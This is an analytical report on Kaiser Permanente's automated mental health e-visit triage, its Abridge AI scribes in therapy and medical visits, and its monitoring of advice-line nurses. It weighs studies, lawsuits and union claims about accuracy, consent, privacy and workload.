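The four runs show that the answers change the referral and that one set of answers led to ordinary booking links, but they are too few to establish the rule behind the referrals. The threshold for therapy lies somewhere between the first two rows of the table, and the threshold for a Kaiser therapist between the last two. The depression and anxiety scores rose together each time, so it isn't clear what happens to someone with severe depression and little anxiety. The software might use the two scores separately, add them together or give extra weight to certain answers.

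Repeating the questionnaire and changing one score at a time would narrow this down, but each run would put invented symptoms into somebody's medical record. Kaiser could make these runs unnecessary by publishing the rule.

The runs are even weaker evidence of harm. The union chose the severity levels to test the software, so there are no real patients whose outcomes could be checked. Measuring harm would require knowing how many members complete the e-visit, how many book the appointment they are offered, and what condition they are in when a clinician first sees them. The union says that members sent to apps and classes may never be properly assessed. That seems right for anyone who accepts the suggestion and doesn't call, but the complaint contains no count of such people.

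Kaiser may not have all of these figures either. In Kaiser Foundation Health Plan's *April 28, 2026 Quarterly Report for Q4 2025* (2026), a progress report to the state, Kaiser said it was still developing a report on how often referred patients connect with outside providers. It said its staff booked about 60% of outside referrals directly in Northern California, compared with more than 98% in Southern California. In the e-visit, members have to click through and book the appointment themselves. Marcucci-Morris told Romeo that low motivation and poor follow-through are among the most common symptoms of depression, so this step could lose some of the people who most need treatment.

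### Whether anyone reads the answers

Kaiser's published description of e-visits doesn't match the screenshots. *Simple online e-visits growing in use among Kaiser Permanente patients*, from the Kaiser Permanente Division of Research, says that a health care professional reviews the member's answers and the member gets a reply by secure message within four hours, usually sooner. In the union's runs, the referral appeared within seconds, too fast for a clinician to have read 15 answers and made a considered decision.

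Kaiser was most likely describing e-visits in general. It offers them for about 30 health concerns, and in its early ones, for complaints such as sore throats and urinary infections, a primary care doctor read each submission and replied. A clinician might also read the mental health answers after the software has made its recommendation. The union doesn't report whether any message arrived in the hours after its test runs. If a clinician had followed up that afternoon with the person who scored 24 and 21, the system would look considerably safer than it does from the screenshots. Union members told CalMatters that they had seen no evidence that a clinician reviews the answers, either immediately or later.

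The same Kaiser article reports reassuring research on e-visits, but none of it concerns mental health. The researchers studied visits in 2024 for urinary infections, acne, seasonal allergies and travel advice. Between 0.1% and 6.5% of e-visit patients needed follow-up care within seven days, similar to the rates for other kinds of visit. The researchers cautioned that people with milder symptoms may have been more likely to choose e-visits.

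Even a well-controlled version of that study would be a poor model for depression. If a patient with a urinary infection doesn't come back within a week, the treatment has probably worked. A depressed patient who doesn't come back may have recovered or given up, and a week is too short to tell which.

### Kaiser's defense

Kaiser spokesperson Lena Howland told CalMatters that the e-visit doesn't use AI in diagnosis, in determining medical necessity or in clinical decisions, which licensed professionals still make. Without details of the technology, her statement doesn't rule out AI in tasks that Kaiser doesn't count as clinical decisions, which might include recommending a referral. But a fixed scoring procedure without AI would produce the same results in all four runs, and Kaiser's own research division refers to the e-visit's "questionnaires and algorithms".

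The union's president, Sophia Mendoza, told Becker's Behavioral Health that Kaiser is using algorithms to replace its therapists' clinical judgment, whether or not the e-visit technically uses AI. The screenshots support her account of what the software does. It offered a choice between two kinds of therapy in the severe run, and apps and classes in the lowest-scoring one. A licensed clinician may have approved the thresholds in advance, but without considering the individual patient.

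Kaiser's better argument is that the e-visit is optional. It calls the questionnaire "an additional path to getting care—not the only path" and says every screen shows a phone number for reaching a live person. Its website lists the e-visit alongside telephone booking and an online chat for scheduling appointments, which is open on weekdays from 8 a.m. to 6:30 p.m. An online form has advantages for someone who works during those hours or finds it hard to talk about depression with a stranger.

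But the phone number is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Kaiser's website says the staff who take these calls use "a brief screening questionnaire" to guide members to the right care, so a member who calls because they distrust the online result may be screened by a telephone service representative using the script.

Kaiser also says that therapists and NUHW representatives gave input when it developed the e-visit. If so, the union was more involved in developing the tool than its complaint suggests. Kaiser hasn't said what the therapists and representatives advised, or whether they agreed to drop the self-harm question and let the software issue referrals by itself.

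### The state's finding on suicide screening

When the DMHC faulted Kaiser's oversight of suicide screening in February 2025, it said professional standards require clinicians to screen for suicide risk or assess it during triage and intake, and again later when there is reason to. The standards also require that patients with a documented risk promptly get suitable care.

The union overstates the DMHC's finding when it says that the agency cited Kaiser "for this precise violation", meaning the lack of suicide screening in the e-visit. The finding concerned Kaiser's services in general, and the investigation behind it began before the e-visit for anxiety and depression existed.

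The standard the department described is a bigger problem for Kaiser than the finding itself. If patients need suicide screening during triage, and some are triaged through the e-visit, the questionnaire should include it. In a footnote, the department cited the Joint Commission, which accredits health care organizations and requires behavioral health providers to use a validated screening tool. The commission gives the PHQ-9 as an example, and Kaiser used that tool with the question about suicide removed.

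Kaiser Foundation Health Plan told the state in April 2026 that it had listed all its relevant policies and had extended its audits of suicide risk assessment to follow-up visits. It expected to finish this work by the end of June. These audits won't protect a member whom the e-visit sent to a self-care app, because that member may never have a visit to audit.

### Evidence from an intake chatbot

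Researchers have studied automated intake elsewhere, but not much. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* notes that most studies look at AI's effect on the patient using it, so little is known about AI in the administrative side of mental health care. Some of the largest studies are of a chatbot from Limbic, the British company whose products Kaiser was evaluating in April 2026.

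In England, people can refer themselves to the National Health Service's talking therapy program, and some local services let them do so through Limbic's chatbot. Habicht and colleagues examined data on 129,400 patients in *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with a personalized self-referral chatbot* (2024). Referrals rose by 15% at services that adopted the chatbot and by 6% at comparable services that did not. The increase was larger among ethnic minority patients (29%) and nonbinary patients (179%). Some patients' comments suggested they found it easier to ask for help when no human was involved.

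*Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency Within Psychotherapy Services* (Rollwage and colleagues, 2023) compared English services with and without the chatbot, using data on 64,862 patients. At services with the chatbot, clinicians spent less time on assessments, and patients had shorter waits, were less likely to drop out and were more likely to recover.

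Limbic employees led both studies, and neither study assigned services to use the chatbot at random, so other differences between the services could explain part of the results. The bigger problem in applying the studies to Kaiser is that the English chatbot collects information for a clinician, who then assesses the patient. The studies are decent evidence for letting software ask the first questions, but they don't test what happens when it also chooses the care and no clinician checks the choice.

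Reports from Rogers Behavioral Health, a Wisconsin provider that adopted Limbic's products after announcing a partnership in late 2024, are much less favorable. They include the case of the patient at severe risk of suicide whom Rogers placed in outpatient care. Behavioral specialist Erin Quinlan also told Romeo that her group classes usually have at least eight people, and that typically at least one of them shouldn't be there. Such patients can quickly become overwhelmed, and some have screamed or tried to leave the building. Kate Zolandz, a former Rogers therapist, also saw more unsuitable placements after Rogers began using Limbic's products, and said they didn't seem to screen for past aggressive behavior.

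Rogers says its licensed clinicians decide on placements. It told Romeo that it uses the tool to gather information and that this gives staff more time for patients. Limbic did not comment to Romeo, but in a case study of its work with Rogers it advertised "real-time routing and prioritization" based on information generated by AI. Both descriptions could be accurate if the software suggests a placement and a clinician approves it. The quality of the decision would then depend heavily on how much time the clinician has and how often they overrule the suggestion. Neither company has published figures on either.

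## Software that records visits and writes the notes

Kaiser denies that AI makes decisions in its telephone screening or e-visit. There is no such dispute about Abridge, the note-taking software that some Kaiser doctors and therapists use during visits. Abridge is generative AI, the kind that writes new text, and Kaiser openly promotes it. Researchers have studied this type of software far more thoroughly than the triage tools, including in randomized trials, but they have done very little of that research in psychotherapy.

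### From microphone to medical record

The clinician asks for the patient's permission and starts recording, usually on a phone. Speech recognition software transcribes the recording, and a large language model drafts a note from the transcript. A similar Microsoft product at Stanford produces the draft within minutes after the recording ends, according to *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*. That draft has separate sections for the history of the illness, the physical examination, test results, and the assessment and plan. The clinician should then check and correct the draft before adding it to the medical record.

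Older dictation software only had to type what a doctor said to it. Newer tools, often called AI scribes, must also organize a wandering conversation into a medical note, which creates more opportunities for error.

Some errors start with misheard words. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, doctors at a Dutch-speaking clinic describe drafts in which the stomach drug pantoprazole became "plantenzorg" (plant care) and the heart drug nebivolol became a statement that the patient reported no fun. Such obvious mistakes are easy to catch. After another patient at the clinic described their cancer treatment, the draft included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy". This error was more worrying because a doctor might have written that line.

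The language model can also leave things out or make them up. *Beyond human ears* describes notes that recorded examinations nobody had performed and diagnoses nobody had made. Omissions may be harder for a clinician to catch than inventions, which are visible in the note. To notice an omission, the clinician has to remember what the patient said, possibly after several more appointments.

### How Kaiser uses Abridge

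Kaiser Permanente (2024) announced the rollout in August 2024, and the software is now available in its 40 hospitals and more than 600 medical offices. Clinicians may choose whether to use it. Kaiser says they must get the patient's consent and review each note for accuracy. It also says it encrypts recordings and transcripts and permanently deletes them within 14 days. UC Davis Health, which also uses Abridge, has a 30-day limit, according to its *Clinical Note-Taking Technology*.

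Kaiser's descriptions have not always been this precise. Greene wrote in *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation*, an article for Kaiser's medical groups, that "the audio recording is not maintained". That may only mean that Kaiser eventually deletes the recording, but a patient could easily conclude that nobody keeps it at all. The deletion limit doesn't cover the finished note, which stays in the patient's record.

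Kaiser is also an investor in Abridge through its venture capital arm, Kaiser Permanente Ventures, though the Los Angeles Times story in GovTech doesn't give the size of the stake. Kaiser told the newspaper that investment decisions are "distinctly separate" from its other decisions. Still, because Kaiser's own staff wrote the main evaluations of its rollout, the stake is a reason to prefer outside evidence where it exists.

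### The therapists' objections

Therapists' most basic objection is to recording therapy at all. Marcucci-Morris, the Oakland social worker, told KQED that she wouldn't want a recording of "my disagreements with a family member or my trauma". She and her colleagues worry that patients who know the software is on will hold back, which deleting the file two weeks later wouldn't prevent.

A leak could also do unusual damage. Nicole Alvarez, a technology policy analyst at the Center for American Progress, said information about someone's mental health can count against them in child custody cases, immigration matters and security clearances. Her comments appear in The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026), which has the fullest account of the therapists' complaints. Adriana Webb, a Kaiser social worker in Los Angeles, said some of her patients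 with HIV don't even want the diagnosis in their chart.

Several therapists told The Markup that the consent process doesn't explain how long Kaiser keeps recordings or who can access them, partly because Kaiser hasn't told the therapists. Kaiser has, however, told reporters at least twice that it keeps recordings for up to 14 days. Marcucci-Morris also said that clinicians tell patients the software will reduce burnout and give their doctor more time with family, so patients may feel guilty about refusing.

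A separate worry is that therapy sessions could be used to train AI. Kaiser says the data it collects is not used to train AI models. Alvarez said contracts between health systems and AI vendors vary widely on this, and on what happens to the data when a contract ends. Recorded visits are valuable to a company like Abridge, which built its product on a data set derived from more than 1.5 million medical encounters, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Kaiser Permanente rolls out Abridge's gen AI clinical tech across 40-hospital system*.

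*Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, November 2026) describes a lawsuit against Dayton Children's Hospital, filed by a parent whose children had received mental health care there. The parent alleges that Abridge used recordings from the hospital to improve its products. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations, and its contract with Abridge may differ from Kaiser's. Kaiser could probably settle most of this argument by showing the union the relevant clauses of its contract with Abridge, but Marcucci-Morris says Kaiser's representatives declined to show the bargaining committee proof of their privacy safeguards.

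The last objection is about workload. KQED health correspondent April Dembosky said Kaiser was excited about the software because it would free clinicians to see more patients in a day. Marcucci-Morris, a union steward, represents colleagues under investigation for late notes or struggling with their caseloads. She said managers often recommend Abridge to them as a way to avoid further discipline. If she is right, using the software is less voluntary than Kaiser's policy suggests.

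There is some evidence that scribes lead to more appointments. Abridge (2025) advertises that clinicians can see additional patients who need urgent attention. *Beyond Time Saved*, an overview from October 2026, cites a multisite study in which modest time savings came with a modest increase in weekly visits. Extra appointments would benefit patients facing long waits.

### The union's survey

Close to half of Kaiser's behavioral health professionals in Northern California said they were uncomfortable with AI tools, including Abridge, being introduced into their clinical practice, according to a NUHW figure reported by the Los Angeles Times. In its story, the Times did not say how many people answered, how the union chose them or how the union worded the question.

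That makes the result hard to use. If the union emailed all 2,400 members and a few hundred replied, those with strong feelings were probably overrepresented. The question also covered AI tools in general, so some of the discomfort may have been about chatbots or automated triage. Even at face value, the survey suggests that opinion was divided, since slightly more than half of respondents did not say they were uncomfortable.

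### How much time the software saves

In 2024, the AMA's *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day* reported that most doctors using an AI scribe at the Permanente Medical Group, Kaiser's Northern California doctors' group, saved an average of one hour a day.

The group's own review of its first year implies a far smaller saving. According to the Kaiser Permanente Division of Research's *AI-assisted notetaking gains steady support from Kaiser Permanente physicians*, 7,260 doctors used scribes in 2,576,627 visits between October 2023 and December 2024 and saved nearly 16,000 hours. That is about 22 seconds per visit, or a little over two hours per doctor for the whole period. Even if all of those hours had gone to the 3,447 doctors who used the software at least 100 times, each would have saved less than five hours. The review covers two vendors' products, because the group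 switched vendors after a 2023 pilot, and doctors chose whether to use them.

Randomized trials deal with that last problem. Paul Lukac and colleagues at UCLA Health ran one of the first, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025). They randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use a competitor called Nabla, or carry on as before for two months. With Nabla, average writing time fell by 41 seconds per note, from 4 minutes 30 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. It also fell by 18 seconds in the control group, so Nabla probably saved about 23 seconds. DAX Copilot made no statistically significant difference.

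These averages are low partly because the doctors turned Nabla on in only 29.5% of visits. If all the time saved came from those visits, the saving would have averaged more than a minute per visit.

The University of Wisconsin trial is more relevant to Kaiser because it tested Abridge. Between August 2024 and March 2025, researchers gave the software to 66 doctors and other practitioners in three randomly chosen waves of 22, so those still waiting could serve as a comparison. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports that the software saved each person 30 minutes a day. A later review, *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, gives the saving as 0.36 hours, or about 22 minutes.

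The smaller figure is closer to what Rotenstein and colleagues found at five academic health systems. They compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes with 6,772 who did not. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. This was by far the largest of the three studies, though it wasn't randomized.

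A saving of 16 to 22 minutes a day is too short for another therapy session, but over a five-day week it adds up to 80 to 110 minutes, enough for one or two. If therapists saved as much time as the doctors in these studies, a manager could use it for extra appointments. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis from August 2026, rates the evidence for time savings as low certainty, so even the doctors' figures could change.

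### Burnout

The results for burnout are more encouraging than those for time. In the UCLA trial, burnout scores improved by about 7% in both software groups compared with the control group. In the Wisconsin trial, scores for exhaustion and feeling disconnected from others fell by 0.44 points. Participants did not become significantly more fulfilled by their work, according to Consultant360.

Doctors using DAX Copilot felt better without saving a significant amount of time. Rebecca Mishuris, one of the researchers on the five-center study, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* that such modest savings were "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout". The work may become less tiring because a doctor no longer has to listen, remember and type at once. Enthusiasm for a new tool could also explain the improvement, since everyone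 in these trials knew whether they had the software and rated their own burnout.

Enthusiasm is an even bigger problem for studies without a control group. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with an AI scribe. The researchers did not compare them with similar clinicians who didn't have the software, and the novelty may not have worn off after 30 days.

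For Kaiser's therapists, it matters more whether the benefit would last if they had to see more patients. In the same study, clinicians became more likely to agree that they could add patients if urgently needed. Neither randomized trial was designed to test how burnout would change if managers then added patients every day.

### Accuracy of the notes

Kaiser's largest study of note quality tracked a ten-week pilot in early 2024, with more than 1,000 doctors and 63,000 visits. Doctors rated the draft note after 14% of visits. Of those ratings, 78% were four or five stars out of five and 7% were one or two. In 1,252 longer questionnaires, doctors gave the notes an average of 4.35 out of 5, with the lowest scores for thoroughness. According to Greene, a minority said the software had trouble keeping track of several speakers, left out information or made wrong assumptions, which doctors then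 corrected.

These ratings show that most doctors liked the drafts, but a busy doctor can give five stars to a note without noticing that it leaves something out. To find such errors, somebody has to compare the note with what people said in the room. Kaiser's Northern California group did a closer check during its 2023 pilot, which used a different vendor's product. It scored 35 samples of the software's output, which averaged 48 out of 50 and contained few invented details. But 35 samples are too few to learn much about rare errors. If one note in a hundred contained a dangerous mistake, a sample of 35 would include no such note about 70% of the time.

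Outside studies also find that the notes are good but contain recurring mistakes. UCLA's doctors said clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", most often omissions and wrong pronouns, and reported one mild safety event. In the Wisconsin trial, average scores on different measures of note quality ranged from 3.97 to 4.99 out of 5. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes and found that all six left something out.

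Clinicians make mistakes in their own notes too, so AI notes should be compared with those. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of AI and clinician notes, each pair from the same appointment. The AI notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 out of 5, against 3.94) and slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). With only 18 pairs, the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

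### Whether the results carry over to therapy

The time savings and relief from typing may well carry over to therapy. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that documentation was "one clear positive use case" for AI in mental health care. In a review at the Permanente Medical Group, scribe users were more likely to work in mental health, emergency medicine or primary care than in other fields. But the review covered doctors, so its mental health users were presumably psychiatrists, whose visits are often about medication. Most of the people NUHW represents are therapists, who spend much longer on what patients say about their lives.

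The largest study in actual psychotherapy comes from Talkspace, an online therapy company that built its own scribe. *AI-Powered Documentation for Mental Health Providers* (McCrudden, Swirbul and colleagues, 2026) examined a year in which 1,528 therapists used the scribe for more than 286,000 notes. Therapists rated only 6.5% of the notes, and about 98% of those ratings were positive.

The Talkspace study also provides the most direct evidence on therapists' workloads. Full-time therapists went from 15.5 sessions a week to 16.5 after the software arrived, and from 18.0 clients to 19.4, with no significant change in working hours. This fits the fear that employers will fill saved time with more patients, but doesn't confirm it, because the study had no control group and a supplementary analysis suggested that caseloads might have grown anyway. The researchers, who all work for Talkspace, also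 couldn't measure time spent on notes.

Talkspace's therapists had to make at least one edit before submitting a note, and the final notes were on average 93% similar to the drafts. McCrudden and colleagues take this as a sign that the drafts needed little work, but it could also mean that therapists didn't check them closely. Similarity is also a poor guide to safety, because a one-word change from "denies suicidal thoughts" to "reports suicidal thoughts" reverses the meaning.

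A therapy note can mislead even when every fact in it has some basis. A patient might say, "Some mornings I wish I wouldn't wake up, but I'd never do anything, because of my kids." A draft with the phrase "patient denies suicidal intent" would be accurate, but it would omit the wish to be dead and the reason for staying alive, both of which the next clinician would want to know. Pronoun errors, among the most common at UCLA, could be just as serious if a draft attributed a brother's suicide attempt to the patient.

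Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) found an example of this kind of rewording in Dubai. For *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, they held discussions with eight psychiatrists and four actors after simulated appointments. One psychiatrist had asked an actor about hearing voices, and the software's draft said the patient "denied auditory hallucinations". The psychiatrist considered this a good translation into clinical language, but the researchers warned that such wording may imply that the clinician assessed a symptom more directly than they did. Another draft wrongly described a patient's mood as "euphoric".

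The simulation also gives therapists a reason to want the software. An actor playing a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder picked at her clothes during appointments, and said psychiatrists noticed this sooner when they weren't typing. The software's drafts also listed parts of the assessment that the psychiatrist had skipped, which might help if the psychiatrist hadn't asked about suicide. But the software works only from sound, so the picking would appear in the note only if the psychiatrist mentioned it aloud or added it afterward.

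More detailed notes don't necessarily lead to better care. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026) compared 20,302 notes from primary care checkups in Massachusetts. Notes written with AI scribes recorded more psychiatric symptoms than notes written with a human scribe or none. But fewer of the visits with AI scribes led to a depression diagnosis, an antidepressant prescription or a mental health referral (14%, compared with 17% of the other visits), according to Psychiatric News' *AI Scribes Note More Psychiatric Symptoms, Lead to Less Diagnosis, Treatment*.

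The doctors who chose AI scribes may have had different patients or habits, so the software didn't necessarily cause the difference. But writing a note may help a doctor think about what to do next, and some of this thinking may be lost when the doctor only edits a draft. The increase in recorded symptoms matters in therapy because a more thorough note puts more of what a patient said in confidence into a permanent record that other clinicians can read.

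### The lawsuit against Sharp HealthCare

Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego hospital system, began using Abridge in April 2025. In November, a patient named Jose Saucedo filed a proposed class action in San Diego Superior Court, accusing Sharp of recording patients without their knowledge. Saucedo said he learned of the recording only when he read the notes from a July appointment, as reported in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025). According to the notes, he had been told about the recording and had consented, but he says neither was true.

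According to the complaint, Abridge inserted such statements automatically. That is technically plausible, because Stanford's Microsoft scribe also has a section in its notes for recording that the patient was notified. If software adds the statement whether or not the conversation took place, no health system, including Kaiser, can rely on it as proof of consent.

California law requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it. Saucedo also argues that Sharp broke the state's medical privacy law by sending identifiable information to an outside company without written authorization. In the complaint, Saucedo estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients and cites a law allowing damages of $5,000 per violation, according to ArcaMax. If a court accepted both figures and counted one violation per patient, Sharp could owe $500 million.

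Sharp declined to discuss the pending case, but told the Los Angeles Times that it protects patients' privacy and does not use AI tools during therapy sessions. Kaiser's therapists worry most about the software's use in those sessions. As of early December 2026, no ruling on Saucedo's claims had been reported.

Patients have since sued other users of Abridge. In April 2026, a group filed a similar case in federal court against Sutter Health and MemorialCare, two more California health systems, according to TechTarget. O'Brien (2026) reported another in Pennsylvania in November in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*. Kaiser is not a defendant in any of these cases.

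The closest court ruling concerns Otter.ai, which transcribes online meetings. In August 2026, a federal judge in California let claims of eavesdropping and real-time interception proceed, but ruled that several plaintiffs hadn't shown they could reasonably expect privacy (Mealey's, *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns*, 2026). A patient in an exam room could probably show that more easily than someone in an online meeting. The ruling doesn't bind the San Diego court, and it only decided which claims could go forward.

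A California bill would require written consent before anyone records a therapy session, which would make consent easier to prove. Kaiser's current rule depends on each clinician asking properly. Ligia Pacheco, a Kaiser social worker in Southern California, told The Markup that at her own medical appointment, her doctor didn't ask permission and just told her the software would be on. When she objected, the doctor stopped the recording but seemed uncomfortable, and Pacheco later switched doctors.

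## Timing and scoring the nurses who answer advice calls

About 1,000 of the 25,000 Kaiser nurses in the California Nurses Association (CNA) work in call centers. They are registered nurses, unlike the clerks on the mental health line, and their callers range from anxious new parents to people with possible heart problems. In July 2026, The Markup published an investigation into how Kaiser monitors them, based on interviews with seven current and former nurses.

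At least three of the nurses were union representatives, and the story appeared just as CNA began negotiating a new contract. But representatives also sit in on colleagues' evaluation meetings, so they have seen how managers treat other nurses.

### The 15-minute call

The nurses said managers routinely criticize those who spend more than 15 minutes on a call, or summon them to an evaluation meeting. Call time counts toward each nurse's monthly score. Kaiser also uses software meant to predict each day whether a nurse is being unproductive or answering calls too slowly. The nurses did not explain what data the software uses or what happens to someone it flags.

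Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, an advice nurse in Vallejo and a union steward, has accompanied colleagues to meetings where managers found nothing wrong with a call except its length. She hasn't seen Kaiser fire anyone for this. Another nurse, Pa Vue, said she lost points for repeating advice to a patient whose unusual symptoms might have indicated a heart problem. She has also seen nurses get lower scores for going against the software's recommendations or for booking an appointment without consulting a doctor.

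Whether nurses should be penalized for overriding the software depends on whether they choose more or less urgent care than it recommends. A nurse who overrides it to tell a patient with chest pain to stay home probably deserves a lower score, but one who sends a patient to a doctor sooner than the software recommends may have noticed something it missed.

Charlotte Capulong, who has worked in nurse call centers for 22 years, says nurses must also follow a script and give no more than two or three pieces of advice per call. They used to get about ten minutes between calls to finish their notes or recover from a hard conversation. Now they typically get 30 seconds or less when the lines are busy, though they get more time at quiet times or with a manager's permission.

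Sanchez once stayed on the phone for more than an hour with a suicidal man until the police reached him, knowing the call would raise her average. Another nurse, who spoke anonymously, took a call from an elderly woman who had just learned she had terminal cancer. The nurse wanted to comfort her but held back for fear of a lower score and a reprimand. If time pressure harms patients, it probably does so more often in calls like the second, where no emergency keeps the nurse on the line.

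The long call would probably have only a small effect on Sanchez's average, though she expected it to last for weeks. Suppose a nurse takes 20 calls a day, averaging 12 minutes each. One call that runs an hour longer than usual raises that day's average to 15 minutes but adds only nine seconds to the average for a month of 400 calls.

Frequent long calls raise the average much more. Nurses said that calls with an interpreter often take 30 minutes or more. If one call in five took 30 minutes for that reason, the same nurse would average 15.6 minutes without working any more slowly, so a fair time target would have to allow for who is calling.

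Kaiser has a reasonable case for tracking call length. With a fixed number of nurses, longer calls mean longer waits, and someone in the queue may be seriously ill. If the average call went from 12 minutes to 15, the same staff could answer only four calls for every five they answer now. Hiring more nurses would solve that problem but would cost Kaiser more money.

### Kaiser's denial

A Kaiser spokesperson told The Markup that the company "does not use Average Handle Time to assess agent performance" and does not enforce call time metrics. Average handle time is the call center industry's term for the average time a worker spends on a call. Kaiser said its call center tools support quality assurance and that people review and oversee them. It declined to share a list of its AI systems, and spokesperson Vincent Staupe said it keeps details of internal technology private for "security and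 operational reasons".

Part of Kaiser's account may be compatible with what the nurses said. Managers could leave the average call time out of the formal score and still question a nurse about one long call, or the score could include an "efficiency" item that depends on time. But Kaiser's statement that it doesn't enforce call times is hard to reconcile with the meetings Sanchez described. Several nurses independently named the same 15-minute threshold, which is decent evidence that managers apply one, at least in some call centers. The form used for the monthly scores would show how much it counts.

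Kaiser drew criticism in 2002 for paying bonuses to call center workers, though not nurses, for keeping calls short. The nurses who spoke to The Markup said they do not encounter such bonuses today.

Sanchez fears that the pressure will lead nurses to quit or retire early. Kaiser says in *We continue normal operations as CNA conducts picketing* (2026) that 95% of its CNA nurses in Northern California stay from one year to the next. That figure is little help in judging whether call center nurses are leaving, because they make up only about 4% of CNA's members at Kaiser. Even if they left at twice the usual rate, overall retention would barely change.

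### The tool that rated empathy

Nurses said Kaiser began testing an AI tool in the summer of 2024 that rated empathy and tone of voice. It assessed patients' voices as well as nurses'. Kaiser declined to answer The Markup's questions about the tool, including whether it had told patients.

This kind of software typically measures features like pitch, loudness, speed and pauses. It learns from recordings that people have labeled, for example as warm or irritated, so its rating estimates how a listener would describe the voice. A nurse can sound warm while giving bad advice, and one who speaks quickly and firmly to get a patient to call an ambulance might sound cold.

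One nurse, speaking anonymously, told The Markup that the AI "did not understand our job and would grade us wrong all the time". The story includes no example of a wrong grade. Debru Carthan, who works in radiology at Kaiser and sits on a union coalition's AI committee, worried that the tool could discriminate against nurses from different cultures. That's plausible, because people differ in how loudly they speak and how much their pitch varies, and software trained mostly on one group's speech may misjudge another's.

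Workers elsewhere have complained of this kind of bias. Salaam told US senators in 2023, in *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*, that workers of color had reported discrimination by software that is supposed to judge empathy. Workers also said such systems failed to recognize certain pronunciations and styles of speech. Salaam is secretary-treasurer of the Communications Workers of America, a union with many call center members, and was passing on their complaints rather than test results.

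To test the software for bias, several trained listeners could rate the same calls without seeing its scores. If its scores differed from theirs more often when nurses had certain accents, Carthan's worry would be justified. The listeners would need varied backgrounds, since they could share the software's bias. It would also be worth asking patients whether they felt cared for, since agreement between the software and the listeners wouldn't prove that.

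Nurses responded with a petition for patient privacy, more transparency and the right to use their professional judgment, and urged managers to seek their input. Kaiser ended the test in November 2024, but union representatives heard that managers might bring the tool back. Kaiser hasn't explained why it ended the test. The petition may have led Kaiser to stop, or the trial may have just finished.

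### What is known about harm to patients

The nurses can't say whether time pressure has hurt anyone, because their contact with a patient ends when they hang up. In 2024 CalMatters requested records from the California Department of Managed Health Care and found no patient complaints against Kaiser about call times.

That is some evidence against a widespread and obvious problem, but it doesn't rule out a subtle one. Patients have no reason to know about a 15-minute threshold, so someone who got poor advice from a rushing nurse would probably complain about the advice or what happened afterward. Michele Ramos, a patient advocate at the nonprofit Consumer Watchdog, said most complaints she hears concern Kaiser's facilities, though many of those patients started on the advice line. She suspects some of the problems began there but has no data connecting them to short calls.

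Kaiser could compare how many patients of fast nurses and how many patients of slow nurses needed emergency care in the few days after their calls. If each call goes to whichever nurse is free, the two groups should be much alike. Comparing patients by the length of their calls would be misleading, because sicker people tend to need longer calls.

### Research on monitored call centers

The evidence on how monitoring affects workers is better. O'Brady and Doellgast (2021), in *Collective Voice and Worker Well-being*, analyzed interviews, focus groups and survey responses from 1,894 American call center workers at six employers. They found that effective unions could reduce emotional exhaustion, a central part of burnout, by getting employers to monitor workers more fairly and use the results for training.

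The Markup reported that earlier research by the pair had linked performance monitoring to higher exhaustion. Their 2021 findings suggest that this depends a great deal on how employers use the information. *Making call center jobs better* (Doellgast and O'Brady, 2020), a report for the Communications Workers of America, likewise concluded that using monitoring to develop workers instead of disciplining them can reduce stress. CNA might therefore be able to help its members by bargaining over how managers use call data, even if Kaiser keeps collecting it.

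These studies are limited evidence about Kaiser. The 2021 survey covered front-line service workers, whose calls rarely involve life-threatening problems. It also relied on workers' own opinions of their union and its effectiveness, and exhausted people may judge both their union and their managers more harshly.

Doellgast and O'Brady also surveyed call centers in four developed countries in 2023. Workers whose employers used AI to manage or monitor them had less time between calls and were more likely to feel emotionally drained, according to The Markup. Nearly half of respondents said AI tools made their jobs more stressful.

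Salaam described a survey from the same year of nearly 3,000 members of the Communications Workers of America. It also involved Cornell and McMaster, the two researchers' universities. Most respondents said automated feedback tools worsened their stress, but tools for finding information or for training improved their job satisfaction. The respondents evidently did not dislike all AI, which makes their complaints about automated feedback more credible.

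Some employers used AI call scores only for coaching, according to Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality*, and their workers could adopt suggestions that made sense and ignore the rest. When companies used the scores in performance evaluations, the context of a call was often lost and the results became more arbitrary. Sanchez understood Kaiser's tone tool to be for grading calls, which is the riskier of the two uses.

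*Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe, 2026) draws on interviews with 34 telecommunications call center workers in Britain and Greece, who blamed management and business models more than the software itself. Much the same could be true at Kaiser, since a manager can time a call with a clock and object that it took 16 minutes, and a contract clause limited to AI wouldn't prevent that.

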